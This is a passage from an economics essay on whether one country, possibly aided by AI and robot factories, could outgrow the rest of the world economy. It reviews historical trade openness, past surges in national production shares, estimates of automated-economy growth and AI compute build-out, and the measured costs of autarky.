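The four views differ on five factual questions: whether places have become steadily less self-sufficient, how fast one country can gain a large share of world production, how much it costs to do without everyone else, what limits the size of a single organisation (and whether AI lifts that limit), and how long technological leads last. The first question matters most to Hanson, who treats growing dependence on others as the normal course of economic history. Two centuries of trade records partly support him, but in some decades countries came to depend on one another less.

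### Two rises and a collapse

World trade openness (exports plus imports as a share of GDP) never exceeded 10% before 1800, according to Our World in Data's *Trade and Globalization*. It then rose, collapsed between the world wars, rose again, and has been roughly flat since about 2008.

| Year | Exports plus imports as a share of world output | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1827 | about 9% | goods |
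| 1870 | 18% | goods |
| 1913 | 32% | goods |
| 1939 | 11% | goods |
| Late 1940s | 17.5% to 20.5% | goods |
| 2008 | about 60% | goods and services |
| 2022 | 63% | goods and services |
| 2025 | just under 60% | goods and services |

The figures from 1870 to the late 1940s come from *Reassessing the Evolution of World Trade, 1870-1949* (Klasing and Milionis, 2012), which covers 51 countries and the United States. The 1827 figure is a rough estimate, half the 1870 figure, based on Fouquin and Hugot's *Back to the Future* (2016). That paper collects 1.9 million records of trade between pairs of countries, some of them from customs archives, and its VoxEU summary reports that exports doubled relative to output between 1827 and 1870.

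The 2022 figure, from Our World in Data (2024), is the highest on record. High energy prices probably contributed, since they raise the value of trade by more than the value of output. The World Trade Organization's *Global Trade Outlook and Statistics* (2026) puts the value of goods and services traded in 2025 at $34.65 trillion. Doubling that to count both exports and imports, and dividing by world output of a little under $120 trillion, gives just under 60%.

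The table overstates the rise since 1913, because the later figures include services such as tourism, shipping and finance. Trade in goods alone was worth $26.26 trillion in 2025, which makes goods openness about 45%, still well above the 32% of 1913.

Economic historians also disagree about whether trade grew relative to output between 1870 and 1913. Fouquin and Hugot find that exports stagnated relative to output, while Klasing and Milionis find that openness, the ratio of trade to output, nearly doubled. Much depends on how researchers estimate the output of countries that kept no national accounts. Many earlier studies divided trade at market prices by output adjusted for purchasing power, which values a haircut in a poor country as highly as one in the United States. This makes a poor country's output look larger and its trade look less important.

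Klasing and Milionis instead estimated what each country's output was worth at market prices, using the relationship between incomes and price levels from 1950 to 1990. With the older method, they would have found that openness rose only from 14% to 23%. When checked against actual accounts for 16 countries, their estimates of output had an average error of 16%, weighted by the size of the economy, compared with 38% for the older method. But if prices in poorer countries were catching up with American prices before 1914, their method would understate how fast output grew and overstate how fast openness rose.

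The sources agree that openness then collapsed. Fouquin and Hugot find that it fell below its early nineteenth-century level, while the World Economic Forum's *This trade data goes all the way back to 1800* (2018) reports that it returned to its mid-century level. The First World War broke up established trade, and after the Great Depression began in 1929, governments raised tariffs and restricted imports. Openness fell most in the richer economies of western Europe, which had led the earlier rise. In Asia, however, trade kept growing relative to output between the wars.

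Klasing and Milionis estimate that openness did not return to its 1913 level until 1974. World output grew several times over in those sixty years, and even in 1939 it was much larger than in 1913. The world economy can therefore grow for a long time while countries trade a smaller share of what they make, although it might have grown faster with more trade.

### What pushed trade up

Openness also depends on how output is divided among countries, so it can change even if trading becomes no easier or harder. In Fouquin and Hugot's example, if there were no barriers and buyers everywhere spread their spending across countries in proportion to what each produces, two equal countries would export 50% of their output, and five equal countries would export 80%. In general, exports as a share of world output would equal 1 minus the sum of the squares of the countries' shares of that output. Ten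 equal villages would export 90%, as in the earlier example.

If one country came to produce 99% of world output, exports would fall to about 2% of the total, even with no tariffs and free transport. A fall in exports as a share of world output could therefore mean that one country was outgrowing the rest. The opposite has happened since the Second World War, when the United States produced an unusually large share of world output. As other economies caught up, trade would have grown somewhat even if barriers had stayed the same. New borders also increase recorded exports. When the Soviet Union broke up, goods that Ukrainian factories were already sending to Russia became exports.

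The same rule shows how far the world is from having no barriers. With the United States producing 25% of world output, China 20% and 55 equal-sized countries the rest, exports would be 89% of world output if there were no barriers. Actual exports in 2025 were about 29%.

Fouquin and Hugot used a more careful version of this comparison and estimated that the extra cost of trading abroad rather than at home has fallen by more than 70% since 1840. About 50 percentage points of that fall came before the Great Depression and about 20 after 1960. Their measure covers everything that discourages foreign trade, including tariffs, freight, language and unstable exchange rates, but it can't separate one cause from another.

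The timing of the fall in trading costs gives some clues to its causes. It began in Europe in the 1840s, before ocean-going steamships, transatlantic telegraph cables or the widespread use of the gold standard. Europe had been mostly at peace since 1815, and governments were cutting tariffs. Between 1827 and 1855, customs duties fell from 33% of the value of imports to 15% in Britain, and from 24% to 12% in France. In the 1870s, cheap grain from Russia and America led most of continental Europe to raise tariffs again, yet the overall cost of trading kept falling, presumably because transport and communication improved faster than tariffs rose. After the Second World War, governments negotiated lower tariffs, European countries abolished customs duties between themselves, and shipping containers and cheaper telephone calls cut costs further.

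Much of the new trade was with neighbours. In 1830, a country traded about 3% less with a partner that was 10% further away. Just before the First World War the difference was 13%, and by 2010 it was 19%. Fouquin and Hugot are not certain why, but neighbours are more likely to sign trade agreements, and complicated products may require buyers and sellers to share a language or meet often. Countries have become less self-sufficient, but many depend more on their own region than on the rest of the world.

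The goods that countries trade have also changed. In the nineteenth century, Britain sold machines and bought Australian wool and Indian tea. Today, France and Germany sell machines to each other. The older pattern looks like Ricardo's comparative advantage, while the newer one comes more from economies of scale.

### Parts that cross several borders

Trade statistics record the full price of a product each time it crosses a border, so they count some work more than once. Suppose country A makes steel worth $40 and sells it to country B, which turns it into an engine worth $70. Country C buys the engine, builds a car worth $100 and sells it to a driver in A.

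| Country | Exports | Value it added | Part of that value bought by foreigners in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (steel) | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| B (engine) | $70 | $30 | $30 |
| C (car) | $100 | $30 | $30 |
| Total | $210 | $100 | $60 |

The three countries have exported $210 of goods to make one car worth $100. The steel was made in A and returns there in the car, so only $60 of the work was done in one country for a buyer in another. If C learned to build the engine itself, total exports would fall by a third, to $140, but the driver in A would still depend on foreigners for $60 of the car.

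Robert Johnson and Guillermo Noguera's *A Portrait of Trade in Value Added over Four Decades* (2017) applied this method to most of the world economy. It divided the value that countries added for foreign buyers by the countries' total exports. In the example, this ratio is $60 divided by $210, or 29%. Worldwide, the ratio fell by about ten percentage points between 1970 and 2009. It fell by about twenty points in manufacturing but rose in other industries. The ratio fell more between countries that signed regional trade agreements and between nearby countries, which fits Fouquin and Hugot's finding about neighbours.

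So the ordinary statistics overstate how quickly countries came to depend on one another's work, but this accounts for only part of the rise. If the ratio went from 85% to 75% while exports doubled, the value added for foreign buyers would still have grown by 76%. The ratio also shows indirect dependence that the ordinary statistics leave out. In those statistics, the driver's country appears to buy only from C, but a strike at the engine factory in B would stop the car from arriving.

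These supply chains grew fastest in the 1990s and 2000s. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2020* found that goods and services crossing at least two borders on the way to their final buyer had grown to about half of world trade, and that their share stopped growing after the financial crisis of 2008. China's changing role is probably one reason. Its combined exports and imports fell from 65% of its output in 2006 to 38% in 2022, according to Our World in Data. Chinese factories used to assemble many imported parts and now make more of those parts themselves, as C did with the engine. China's domestic market also grew faster than its sales abroad. Measured by trade as a share of output, China became more self-sufficient, but its customers came to depend on it more, and in 2024 it was the largest source of imported goods for about 40% of countries.

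The newest growth in supply chains comes from the equipment that AI needs, such as chips and servers. The Business Times' *WTO lifts goods trade forecast on AI boom but cuts services outlook* (2026) reports that trade in these goods was 67% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. It made up 14.8% of all goods trade, about double its share from 2016 to 2023. A chip is counted several times if one country makes it, another packages it and a third puts it into a server, so the work involved has probably grown less than the trade. Ten economies handled about 85% of the exports and 80% of the imports of these goods in 2025, so the AI boom has made a small group of places much more dependent on one another, but not most countries.

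### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

The United States sharply raised its tariffs in 2025, which tested how easily policy can reverse the trend. The value of imports affected by new tariffs and similar measures worldwide rose more than fourfold in a year, according to *Large increase in new tariffs but also measures to ease global trade* (2025), a WTO announcement reprinted by SUFE, a Chinese university. This was the widest coverage in more than 15 years of WTO monitoring.

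The volume of goods traded worldwide still rose by 4.6% in 2025, almost twice the 2.4% that the WTO had forecast that October. Trade in goods and services together grew by about 4.7%, while world output grew by 2.9%. According to the WTO, the tariffs affected trade less than it first expected because the United States suspended many of them until August and exempted many products, and because few countries retaliated. American companies also rushed to import goods before the tariffs took effect, which brought forward some trade from later months.

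AI investment accounted for almost half of the growth in goods trade. Everything else contributed only about 2.4 percentage points, less than the growth of world output, so openness might well have fallen in 2025 without the AI boom. Tariffs may also have held trade back, but the growth figures alone aren't enough to tell by how much.

The effect on who trades with whom is easier to see. American imports from China fell by 29% in 2025, according to *AI investment and Middle East conflict shape outlook for global trade* (Staiger, 2026). Some Asian exporters sold more to South America and Africa instead. Under "most-favoured-nation" terms, a country charges all WTO members the same tariff. Staiger, the WTO's chief economist, also reports that the share of world trade on these terms fell from 80% in 2024 to about 72%.

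By October 2026 the WTO expected goods trade to grow by 3.9% that year, up from the 1.9% it had forecast in March. It cut its forecast for growth in services trade from 4.8% to 3.3%, because conflict in the Middle East had made fuel and travel more expensive. Trade had shifted towards political allies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the WTO found that the gap between rival blocs was no longer widening. So far, governments have redirected trade more than they have reduced it. That could change, because the interwar collapse took much longer than two years and much of the recent growth depends on a single investment boom.

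### What trade figures leave out

National trade statistics don't count specialisation inside a country. If the ten villages joined to form one nation, its openness would be zero, yet every village would still get 90% of its goods from the others. This is one reason the United States is much less open than most European countries. A computer maker in Texas that buys software from California is trading over a distance that would cross several borders in Europe.

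Hanson's claim is much stronger for households and towns than for countries. Countries became more self-sufficient in the 1930s, but few families or towns went back to making everything they used. Over the twentieth century as a whole, households became far less self-sufficient. About four in ten Americans lived on farms in 1900, and fewer than two in a hundred do now.

The growth of services also distorts the figures, because it can hide how much more of everything else is traded. Most of what rich countries produce is now services, and many of these, such as haircuts, schooling and nursing, are hard to sell abroad. Suppose a country exports only goods. Its farms and factories produce 60% of its output and export a fifth of what they make, so exports are 12% of output. Later they produce only 30% of output but export two-thirds of what they make. Exports have risen to just 20% of output,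 even though the share of goods sold abroad has more than tripled.

Trade in services is growing as well, and was worth $9.56 trillion in 2025, more than a quarter of all trade. Companies can sell software, advice and AI models abroad without shipping anything. So if German factories pay American companies for AI, as in Davidson's example, Germany becomes less self-sufficient even though the robots and workers are German.

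Countries still produce mostly for their own people. Exports are about 29% of world output, and if roughly three-quarters of their value is work done for foreign buyers, people in other countries buy about 22% of what the world produces. Even China's exports are small compared with most of its customers' economies. The Netherlands, which imports a great deal, buys goods from China worth about 10% of its output, and most countries buy much less. These percentages are a poor guide to what a country would lose if trade stopped, because even a small share of spending can include things it can't easily replace.

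Openness also doesn't measure the terms on which people trade. In *Unequal Exchange and North-South Relations*, Nievas and Piketty (2025) reconstructed trade and payments between 57 countries and regions since 1800. Europe as a whole imported more than it exported throughout the century before the First World War. From 1880 to 1914 the gap was 3% to 4% of its output a year, and Europe covered it with income from the assets it owned abroad. It had first built up those assets largely with money taken from colonies, including Indian taxes sent to Britain and the debt that France imposed on Haiti. The first great rise in trade therefore partly reflected force, as well as the gains from specialising.

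### Whether the trend could reverse

In *Une brève histoire des mondialisations commerciales*, Fouquin, Hugot and Jean describe the long rise in trade between countries as neither linear nor irrevocable, and the interwar years support this view. War and government policy cut the share of output that countries traded by about two-thirds in 26 years, even though ships and telegraphs improved over that period. A bloc that decided to leave the world economy, as Davidson imagines, would be doing something governments have partly done before.

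Trade recovered because specialising still offered gains, so countries could make themselves richer by removing the barriers. Whether that remains true depends on how the cost of making things at home compares with the cost of buying them elsewhere and bringing them in. Suppose a pot costs 10 coins to make in an ordinary village and 6 in the pottery village, and transport costs 3. The ordinary village would buy the pot for 9 coins. A tariff of 2 coins would raise the price to 11, and the village would make its own.

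New technology could have the same effect as a tariff, even if everyone has it. Suppose AI and robots halve the cost of making pots everywhere, but transport still costs 3 coins. The village can now make a pot for 5 coins, while one from the pottery village costs 3 to make and 3 to deliver. The pottery village still makes pots for 2 coins less, but that saving no longer covers the cost of transport. This is a problem for Hanson's argument that groups who trade will always be able to use the same technology as groups who don't, because although they will, the technology may give them less reason to trade.

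AI could also make trade cheaper by driving trucks, translating contracts and finding suppliers. If transport costs halved as well, a pot from the pottery village would cost 4.5 coins, and the village would keep buying it.

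## How fast one country has gained a large share of world production

Britain and China both quickly increased their shares of world manufacturing while trading with the rest of the world. Britain's share grew twelvefold between 1750 and 1880, and China's grew about tenfold between 1990 and 2021, but neither country ended up with more than about 30%.

| Episode | Share at the start | Share at the end | Years taken | Time for the share to double |
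|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, manufacturing, 1750–1880 | 1.9% | 22.9% | 130 | 36 years |
| Britain's fastest stretch, 1800–1860 | 4.3% | 19.9% | 60 | 27 years |
| Britain, total output, 1700–1870 | 2.9% | 9.0% | 170 | 104 years |
| United States, manufacturing, 1860–1900 | 7.2% | 23.6% | 40 | 23 years |
| China, manufacturing, 1990–2021 | about 3% | 30% | 31 | 9 years |
| China's fastest stretch, 2004–2010 | 9% | 18% | 6 | 6 years |

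The British and American manufacturing figures come from a table in Macmillan's textbook *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* and match the economic historian Paul Bairoch's estimates. The total output figures are Angus Maddison's. The Chinese figures from 2004 onwards are World Bank data reported in Opportimes' *China leads global value-added manufacturing* (2025). The rows are only roughly comparable because Bairoch estimated the volume of goods, including handicrafts, while the World Bank measures value added in dollars.

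### Britain, 1750 to 1880

Britain's rise was fastest in cotton. Spinning machines, driven first by water and then by steam, cut the price of fine yarn by more than 80% between 1786 and 1807. The mills could make far more than the home market could buy, so Britain came to export more than half of its cotton goods. It imported all of its raw cotton, much of it grown by enslaved people in the United States, and by the 1880s it also imported most of its wheat.

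Part of Britain's gain in share came from decline elsewhere. China and South Asia together made 57% of the world's manufactures in 1750 but 15% in 1880, as hand spinners and weavers lost customers to machine-made cloth. The Asian figures for 1750 are rough because nobody counted what households spun and wove for themselves, and an error in those figures would also change Britain's starting share.

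After 1880 British factories kept producing more each year, but Britain's share fell to 18.5% by 1900. Over the same twenty years Germany's share rose from 8.5% to 13.2% and America's from 14.7% to 23.6%. Both countries had learned to use British techniques. The United States also had its own coal, iron and cotton, and by 1900 it had nearly twice as many people as Britain.

### The eightfold comparison

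Davidson uses Britain's rise to estimate how far AI could raise the United States' share of world output. By his figures, Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%. The United States now produces one unit for every three that other countries produce. If its output grew eightfold relative to theirs, it would produce eight units for every three, or about 72% of the world total.

But the 1% is for 1500 and the 8% is for 1900. In Maddison's figures, Britain's share doubled about three times between 1500 and 1870, and nearly half of that growth came before 1700, when there were no steam engines or spinning mills. Britain's share grew in that early period because its population was growing faster than the world's. The next table repeats Davidson's calculation for other periods. For each period, it takes the factor by which Britain's output rose relative to everyone else's and applies it to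 the United States.

| Period | Britain's share | Rise relative to the rest of the world | Resulting American share, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output, 1500–1870 | 1.1% to 9.0% | 8.9 times | 75% |
| Total output, 1700–1870 | 2.9% to 9.0% | 3.3 times | 52% |
| Total output, 1820–1870 | 5.2% to 9.0% | 1.8 times | 38% |
| Manufacturing, 1750–1880 | 1.9% to 22.9% | 15 times | 84% |

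The period from 1700 to 1870 fits the Industrial Revolution best, since starting in 1820 misses the first decades of the cotton mills. Using it puts the United States only just above half of world output, the share it would need to outgrow everyone else. The manufacturing row puts the United States further above half, and it is also a reasonable comparison because AI might transform nearly all industries, whereas steam and spinning machines transformed only a few.

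I would therefore put little weight on the 72%.

Britain's rise also took 170 years, and its economy was so small at the start that nearly all the world's customers lived abroad. A country that already produces a quarter of world output has a smaller foreign market relative to the size of its economy.

### American war production, 1940 to 1944

During the Second World War, the United States expanded some industries far faster than Britain ever had. It built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, so production doubled about once a year. Total economic output grew more slowly, rising by about 75% over the same period, a rate that would double it in roughly five years.

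Much of this growth came from people and factories the country already had. Unemployment fell from about one worker in seven in 1940 to about one in eighty in 1944. Car makers stopped making cars in early 1942 and turned to aircraft engines and tanks. New plants, most of them paid for by the government, took time to reach full production. Ford broke ground for its Willow Run bomber factory in Michigan in spring 1941 but did not reach the planned rate of a bomber an hour until 1944.

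The country imported nearly all its natural rubber from South-East Asia until Japan seized the plantations in early 1942. The government then built a synthetic rubber industry in about two years. The country also got valuable technology from Britain, including the device that made compact radar possible. Shortages of steel, copper, aluminium and workers limited how fast production grew. Production levelled off in 1944, when the armed forces had most of what they needed.

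By then the United States was making roughly 40% of the world's munitions. Its share of world manufacturing reached nearly 45% in 1953, the highest for any country in Bairoch's estimates. The war had wrecked factories in Europe and Japan, and the American share fell as both rebuilt.

### China since 1990

China moved hundreds of millions of people from farms into factories and cities, and for years it invested more than 40% of its output. Foreign companies brought designs, machines and customers. China imported huge quantities of iron ore, oil, chips and machine tools, and it is still the largest buyer of industrial inputs (Baldwin 2025, *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?*).

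Exports explain less of this growth than China's reputation as the world's factory suggests. In an earlier column, Baldwin calculated that China exported 11% of its manufacturing production in 1995, 18% at the peak in 2004 and 13% in 2020. Most of the extra goods went to Chinese buyers. China's fastest gains in the dollar figures were also partly due to the yuan, which rose by about a fifth against the dollar between 2004 and 2010, and to the financial crisis, which cut production in richer countries.

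China's share then stopped climbing. Baldwin dates the change to about 2015 and finds that China lost almost a percentage point between 2020 and 2022, while the United States, India and several others gained. In the World Bank figures, China's share rises until 2021 and then falls from 30% to 27% by 2024. Among more recent figures, IBTimes UK's *China Tightens Its Grip on Global Manufacturing as US Share Slides* gives 28%, and Lyu and Chen (2026), in *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world*, a commentary for the Chinese state news agency, give nearly 30% for 2025. None of these figures shows a return to the earlier pace. China's workforce is shrinking, its wages have risen, and it has fewer foreign techniques left to copy.

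The United Nations Industrial Development Organization nevertheless expects China to have 45% of world industrial output by 2030 and the United States 11%, according to ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025). To rise from 30% to 45% in five years, China would have to gain on the rest of the world about as fast as it did between 2004 and 2010. Its present share is a little below the 33% it had in 1750, when it had more than a quarter of the world's people.

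### The speed a takeover would need

A share can't double once it has passed 50%, so growth is easier to measure as the ratio of a country's output to the rest of the world's. A country with 25% of world output has to triple that ratio to reach 50%, which takes 1.6 doublings. To reach 99%, it has to increase the ratio 297-fold, which takes 8.2 doublings.

| Pace | Time to double relative to the rest | From 25% to 50% | From 25% to 99% |
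|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's manufacturing, 1800–1860 | 24 years | 39 years | 200 years |
| China's manufacturing, 2004–2021 | 8 years | 13 years | 66 years |
| Leader's output doubles every year, others' every two years | 2 years | 3.2 years | 16 years |
| Leader's output doubles every year, others' stays the same | 1 year | 1.6 years | 8.2 years |

At China's pace, a country could go from a quarter of the world economy to half of it in 13 years, which is less time than China kept up that pace. Reaching 99% would mean keeping it up for about four times as long as China did. China is therefore a precedent for the pace that would give a country a majority within a generation, but only in manufacturing and from a much lower starting share. No country in these records has gained a majority, even of manufacturing.

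The last two rows assume that other countries don't also start doubling their output every year. If they follow the same path after a delay, the leading country's share depends on how long the delay is. With yearly doubling, a country that starts at 25% of world output needs a lead of about 19 months to reach half, and a six-month lead would take it only to 32%.

### How fast factories could copy themselves

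No large economy has ever doubled in a year. Forecasters who think this could happen assume that robots will build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations they need. *The Industrial Explosion* describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and with present technology the robots and their factories could double about once a year. In the last stage, tiny machines build things almost atom by atom, and Davidson thinks doubling could take only weeks at the limits of technology.

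Damon Binder, a physicist by training, calculates in an article for AI Frontiers that a fully automated economy could double in size every year. He starts from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings it holds. He replaces the human workers with robots and computer chips, adds the cost of making those, and works out the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they put all their output into expansion. He assumes no new technology.

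The method has worked well on a smaller problem. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and was within a couple of percentage points. But his projection covered five years of ordinary growth. Using the tables means assuming that an industry ten times as large needs ten times as much of every input, and nobody has tested that assumption on an economy that grows tenfold in a few years.

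A cruder calculation gives a slower rate. Davidson estimates that the world's physical capital is worth about four times its annual output. An economy with that ratio would grow by at most 25% a year, even if it reinvested all its output, so it would take at least three years to double. Binder's machine economy grows faster, presumably because it makes mainly machinery, materials and energy, and leaves out most houses, shops and offices, which require a lot of capital.

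Growth is somewhat slower in Binder's own variations. If people consumed half of the output, doubling would take 20 months. Allowing for the time to construct buildings, it would still take well under two years, and giving up fossil fuels would bring it closer to two. These rates apply only once the machine economy exists. Binder expects total production to take several years to double from today's factories, because there are few robots and too few machine tools to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. The first doubling would therefore be about as fast as the American economy's growth during the war.

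Mining is only about 1% of output, so Binder argues that even large increases in its cost would hardly matter, and that oil is the only resource that would truly run short. But a new mine often takes more than ten years from discovery to production, and a copper shortage could delay the building of motors and power lines even if copper adds little to their price. Robots might dig faster, but much of the delay comes from surveys, permits and disputes over land. New long-distance power lines in the United States can take a decade for similar reasons.

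Binder expects regulation to slow the build-up without stopping it, because companies would move to a state or country with looser rules. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he defends doubling roughly every year even under heavy regulation. Being able to move makes fast growth more likely, but makes it harder for one country to keep that growth to itself. If robot factories can go almost anywhere, they will probably end up in many places, unless one country controls the AI that runs them.

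He also argues that if machines could do all but one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to the remaining one, and production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short. This assumes the freed workers can learn the remaining task, which is more likely if it is fitting pipes than if it is designing chip factories. Erdil and Besiroglu consider explosive growth plausible, but they include physical bottlenecks and the strength of regulation among the open questions that rule out high confidence.

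### The growth of AI computing

The fastest large build-up under way is in AI chips and the data centres that house them. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. This growth is somewhat faster than that of American aircraft production in the war.

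Better chips account for part of the growth. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for electrical power, a closer measure of physical size, has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An older survey of more than 500 systems, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found a similar gap from 2019 to 2025, when the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months and their cost and power use doubled every year.

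Companies can build AI data centres quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built its Colossus data centre in 122 days and doubled it to 200,000 chips in another 92. It saved time by moving into an existing factory building in Memphis. Epoch AI's records, however, put the two milestones five and a half months apart. Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power.

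The largest AI data center in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The largest future site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, which is expected to reach 2,263 megawatts in the spring of 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site would double in about 16 months rather than ten. The list includes only projects already under construction, so a larger one could still overtake the Wisconsin site.

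Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, and China about 10%. But American data centres depend on outside inputs to expand. Most of their chips come from Taiwan, much of their memory comes from South Korea, and the money comes from the rest of the economy. Aircraft production was similarly able to double every year because it was a small industry that could draw workers and metal from a much larger economy.

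Spending on AI data centres and computing equipment made up 1.4% of American output in early 2026, twice its earlier share. Another five doublings would take it to 45%, slightly more than the war effort's peak share. Computing power can grow faster than spending as long as chips keep improving, but after that its growth depends on how fast the economy can make everything else.

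## What it costs to do without the rest of the world

Countries almost never stop all their foreign trade, so there are few chances to measure what isolation costs. Economists who studied the two best-documented cases, Japan in the 1850s and the United States in 1808, put the loss at less than a tenth of national income. In Davidson's example of a sudden end to trade, by contrast, output fell by two-thirds. If the smaller figures apply to a large modern economy, it could stop trading with the rest of the world at a fairly small loss of income, and Hanson's argument that no place can outgrow a world it depends on would be much weaker.

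### Japan opens its ports

For more than two hundred years Japan's rulers allowed almost no foreign trade. The Dutch could send one ship a year, and by the 1820s only three or four Chinese junks came. American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan opened its ports in July 1859 under a treaty signed the year before. Western governments also made it keep its tariffs at 5% or less. By the late 1860s Japan had nearly free trade.

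Economists call an event like this a natural experiment, because one thing changed quickly and for reasons outside the economy. In *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade* (2005), Bernhofen and Brown used it to estimate the gains from trade that Japan had been missing. They took the goods that Japan traded between 1868 and 1875, scaled the amounts down to fit its economy in the early 1850s, and valued them at the prices people had paid before the ports opened.

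If the silk Japan exported would have been worth 10 coins at the old prices, and the cloth it got in return 14, then trade left the country at most 4 coins better off. The gain might be smaller, since farmers who switch to silk may find each extra bale harder to produce. By this method, trade would have raised Japanese incomes in the early 1850s by no more than 8% or 9%.

Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from woollen cloth and muskets. Japan had no sheep and its gunmaking had stagnated, so these goods had no ordinary domestic prices. Bernhofen and Brown relied instead on the high prices that a few Dutch and Chinese cargoes had fetched. That makes the largest part of their estimate the least certain, but the estimate still suggests that a country gains most from importing goods it can't easily make.

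The estimate leaves out new technology, because Japan imported hardly any foreign machinery until the mid-1870s. The Japanese still spun cotton by hand in the 1850s, long after British mills had switched to machines. Bernhofen and Brown think the gains from faster progress were probably much larger than the ones they measured.

### The American embargo

In December 1807 President Thomas Jefferson persuaded Congress to ban American ships from sailing to foreign ports, though ships already abroad could still bring cargoes home. He wanted to protect the ships from the British navy and put pressure on Britain. The embargo lasted 14 months, and exports of American goods fell by more than 80%.

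Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, calculated the cost from monthly prices. Cotton, flour, tobacco and rice piled up at home and their prices fell by about 27%, while the prices of imported goods rose by about a third. At those prices, the imports Americans bought in 1807 would have cost $113 million, and the exports and shipping services that paid for them would have earned $66 million.

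The difference, $47 million, would have been the loss if all trade had stopped and nobody had adjusted. Irwin subtracted about $9 million, mainly for customs revenue on the goods that still arrived, and about $5 million because people changed what they made or bought. That left $33 million, or 4.9% of national output. His range is 4.2% to 5.5%, because he had to guess how much people had adjusted.

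Nearly half of American imports were goods such as sugar, coffee, tea and wine, which people could live without. Few American workshops needed foreign parts to keep running, and the country grew its own food. The same was broadly true of Japan, which had supplied itself for two centuries. Both cases therefore show what isolation cost economies that had never relied on foreign suppliers for essential inputs.

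Even so, Americans did not put up with a 5% loss for long. The House of Representatives had approved the embargo by 82 votes to 45, but in February 1809 it voted 82 to 33 against keeping it. Members from New England, whose merchants had lost their trade, voted 28 to 1 against it. A modern government that wanted to leave the world economy might face similar opposition, because a loss that is small on average can ruin particular industries and regions.

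### A formula for the loss

Economists can also estimate the cost of isolation for countries that have never tried it. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many different models of trade lead to the same formula:

Loss from autarky = 1 − λ^(1/ε)

λ is the share of a country's spending that goes on domestic goods. ε measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic suppliers. If ε is 5, a 1% rise in the price of imports reduces spending on them by about 5% relative to spending on domestic goods.

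The formula follows from the effects of a small rise in import prices. Real income falls by the percentage rise in price times the share of spending on imports, 1 − λ. Buyers also switch to domestic goods, which raises λ by a percentage ε times as large as the fall in income. Each 1% rise in λ therefore goes with a fall in real income of 1/ε per cent. Adding up these falls until λ reaches 100%, when there are no imports, gives the formula.

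| Share of spending on domestic goods | Loss if ε = 1 | Loss if ε = 2 | Loss if ε = 5 | Loss if ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% (the United States in 2000) | 7% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 60% (a very open economy) | 40% | 22.5% | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| 10% (one of the ten specialised villages) | 90% | 68% | 37% | 21% |

*The US Gains from Trade* (Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2018) gives 5 as a typical estimate of ε. At that value, the United States would lose 1.4% of its income by giving up all trade, which is less than six months of growth at 3% a year. For the loss to be two-thirds, as in Davidson's example, ε would have to be about 0.07.

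This poses a difficulty for the argument of Hanson, who wrote that specialising has made the modern world rich beyond our ancestors' dreams. A country with hundreds of millions of people may keep most of those benefits without foreign trade, because its regions can still trade with one another. His argument still works well for a company or a small country, which buys a far larger share of what it uses from outside, but it is much weaker for the United States or China and weaker still for a large bloc.

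But the formula gives implausible answers for very small places. If ε were 5, it implies that a town that makes 1% of what it uses would lose 60% of its income if it stopped trading. In reality the town would soon run out of fuel, medicine and spare parts, and would struggle to earn the remaining 40% without them. The formula treats all imports as one bundle that domestic producers can replace if the price is high enough, but an economy needs particular goods.

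Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare estimated larger losses for the United States when they used more detailed models. The loss was 1.8% with a single industry, 4.4% with many industries, and 8.3% when the model also included the imported parts and materials that American factories use.

*Why Trade Matters After All* (Ossa, 2012) explains why using an average ε understates the loss. Imports in a typical industry don't matter much, but imports in a few industries are critical to the rest of the economy. Suppose spending is divided equally between two industries, and 7% of the spending in each goes to imports. In one, foreign goods are easy to replace and ε is 10. In the other, they are hard to replace and ε is 0.5. The average ε is 5.25, which implies a loss of 1.4%. Calculating the loss for each industry and then combining them gives 7.3%, nearly all of it from the industry where foreign goods are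 hard to replace.

### Germany loses its Russian gas

Germany was buying about 55% of its natural gas from Russia when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. German politicians, companies and unions then argued about what would happen if the gas stopped. The head of the chemical company BASF asked whether the country wanted to destroy its entire economy.

Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues (2022), in *What if?*, forecast that losing Russian energy would lower German output by 0.5% to 3% in the short run. They assumed Germany would still have to manage with 30% less gas after finding other supplies and burning more coal for electricity. Studies paid for by unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%.

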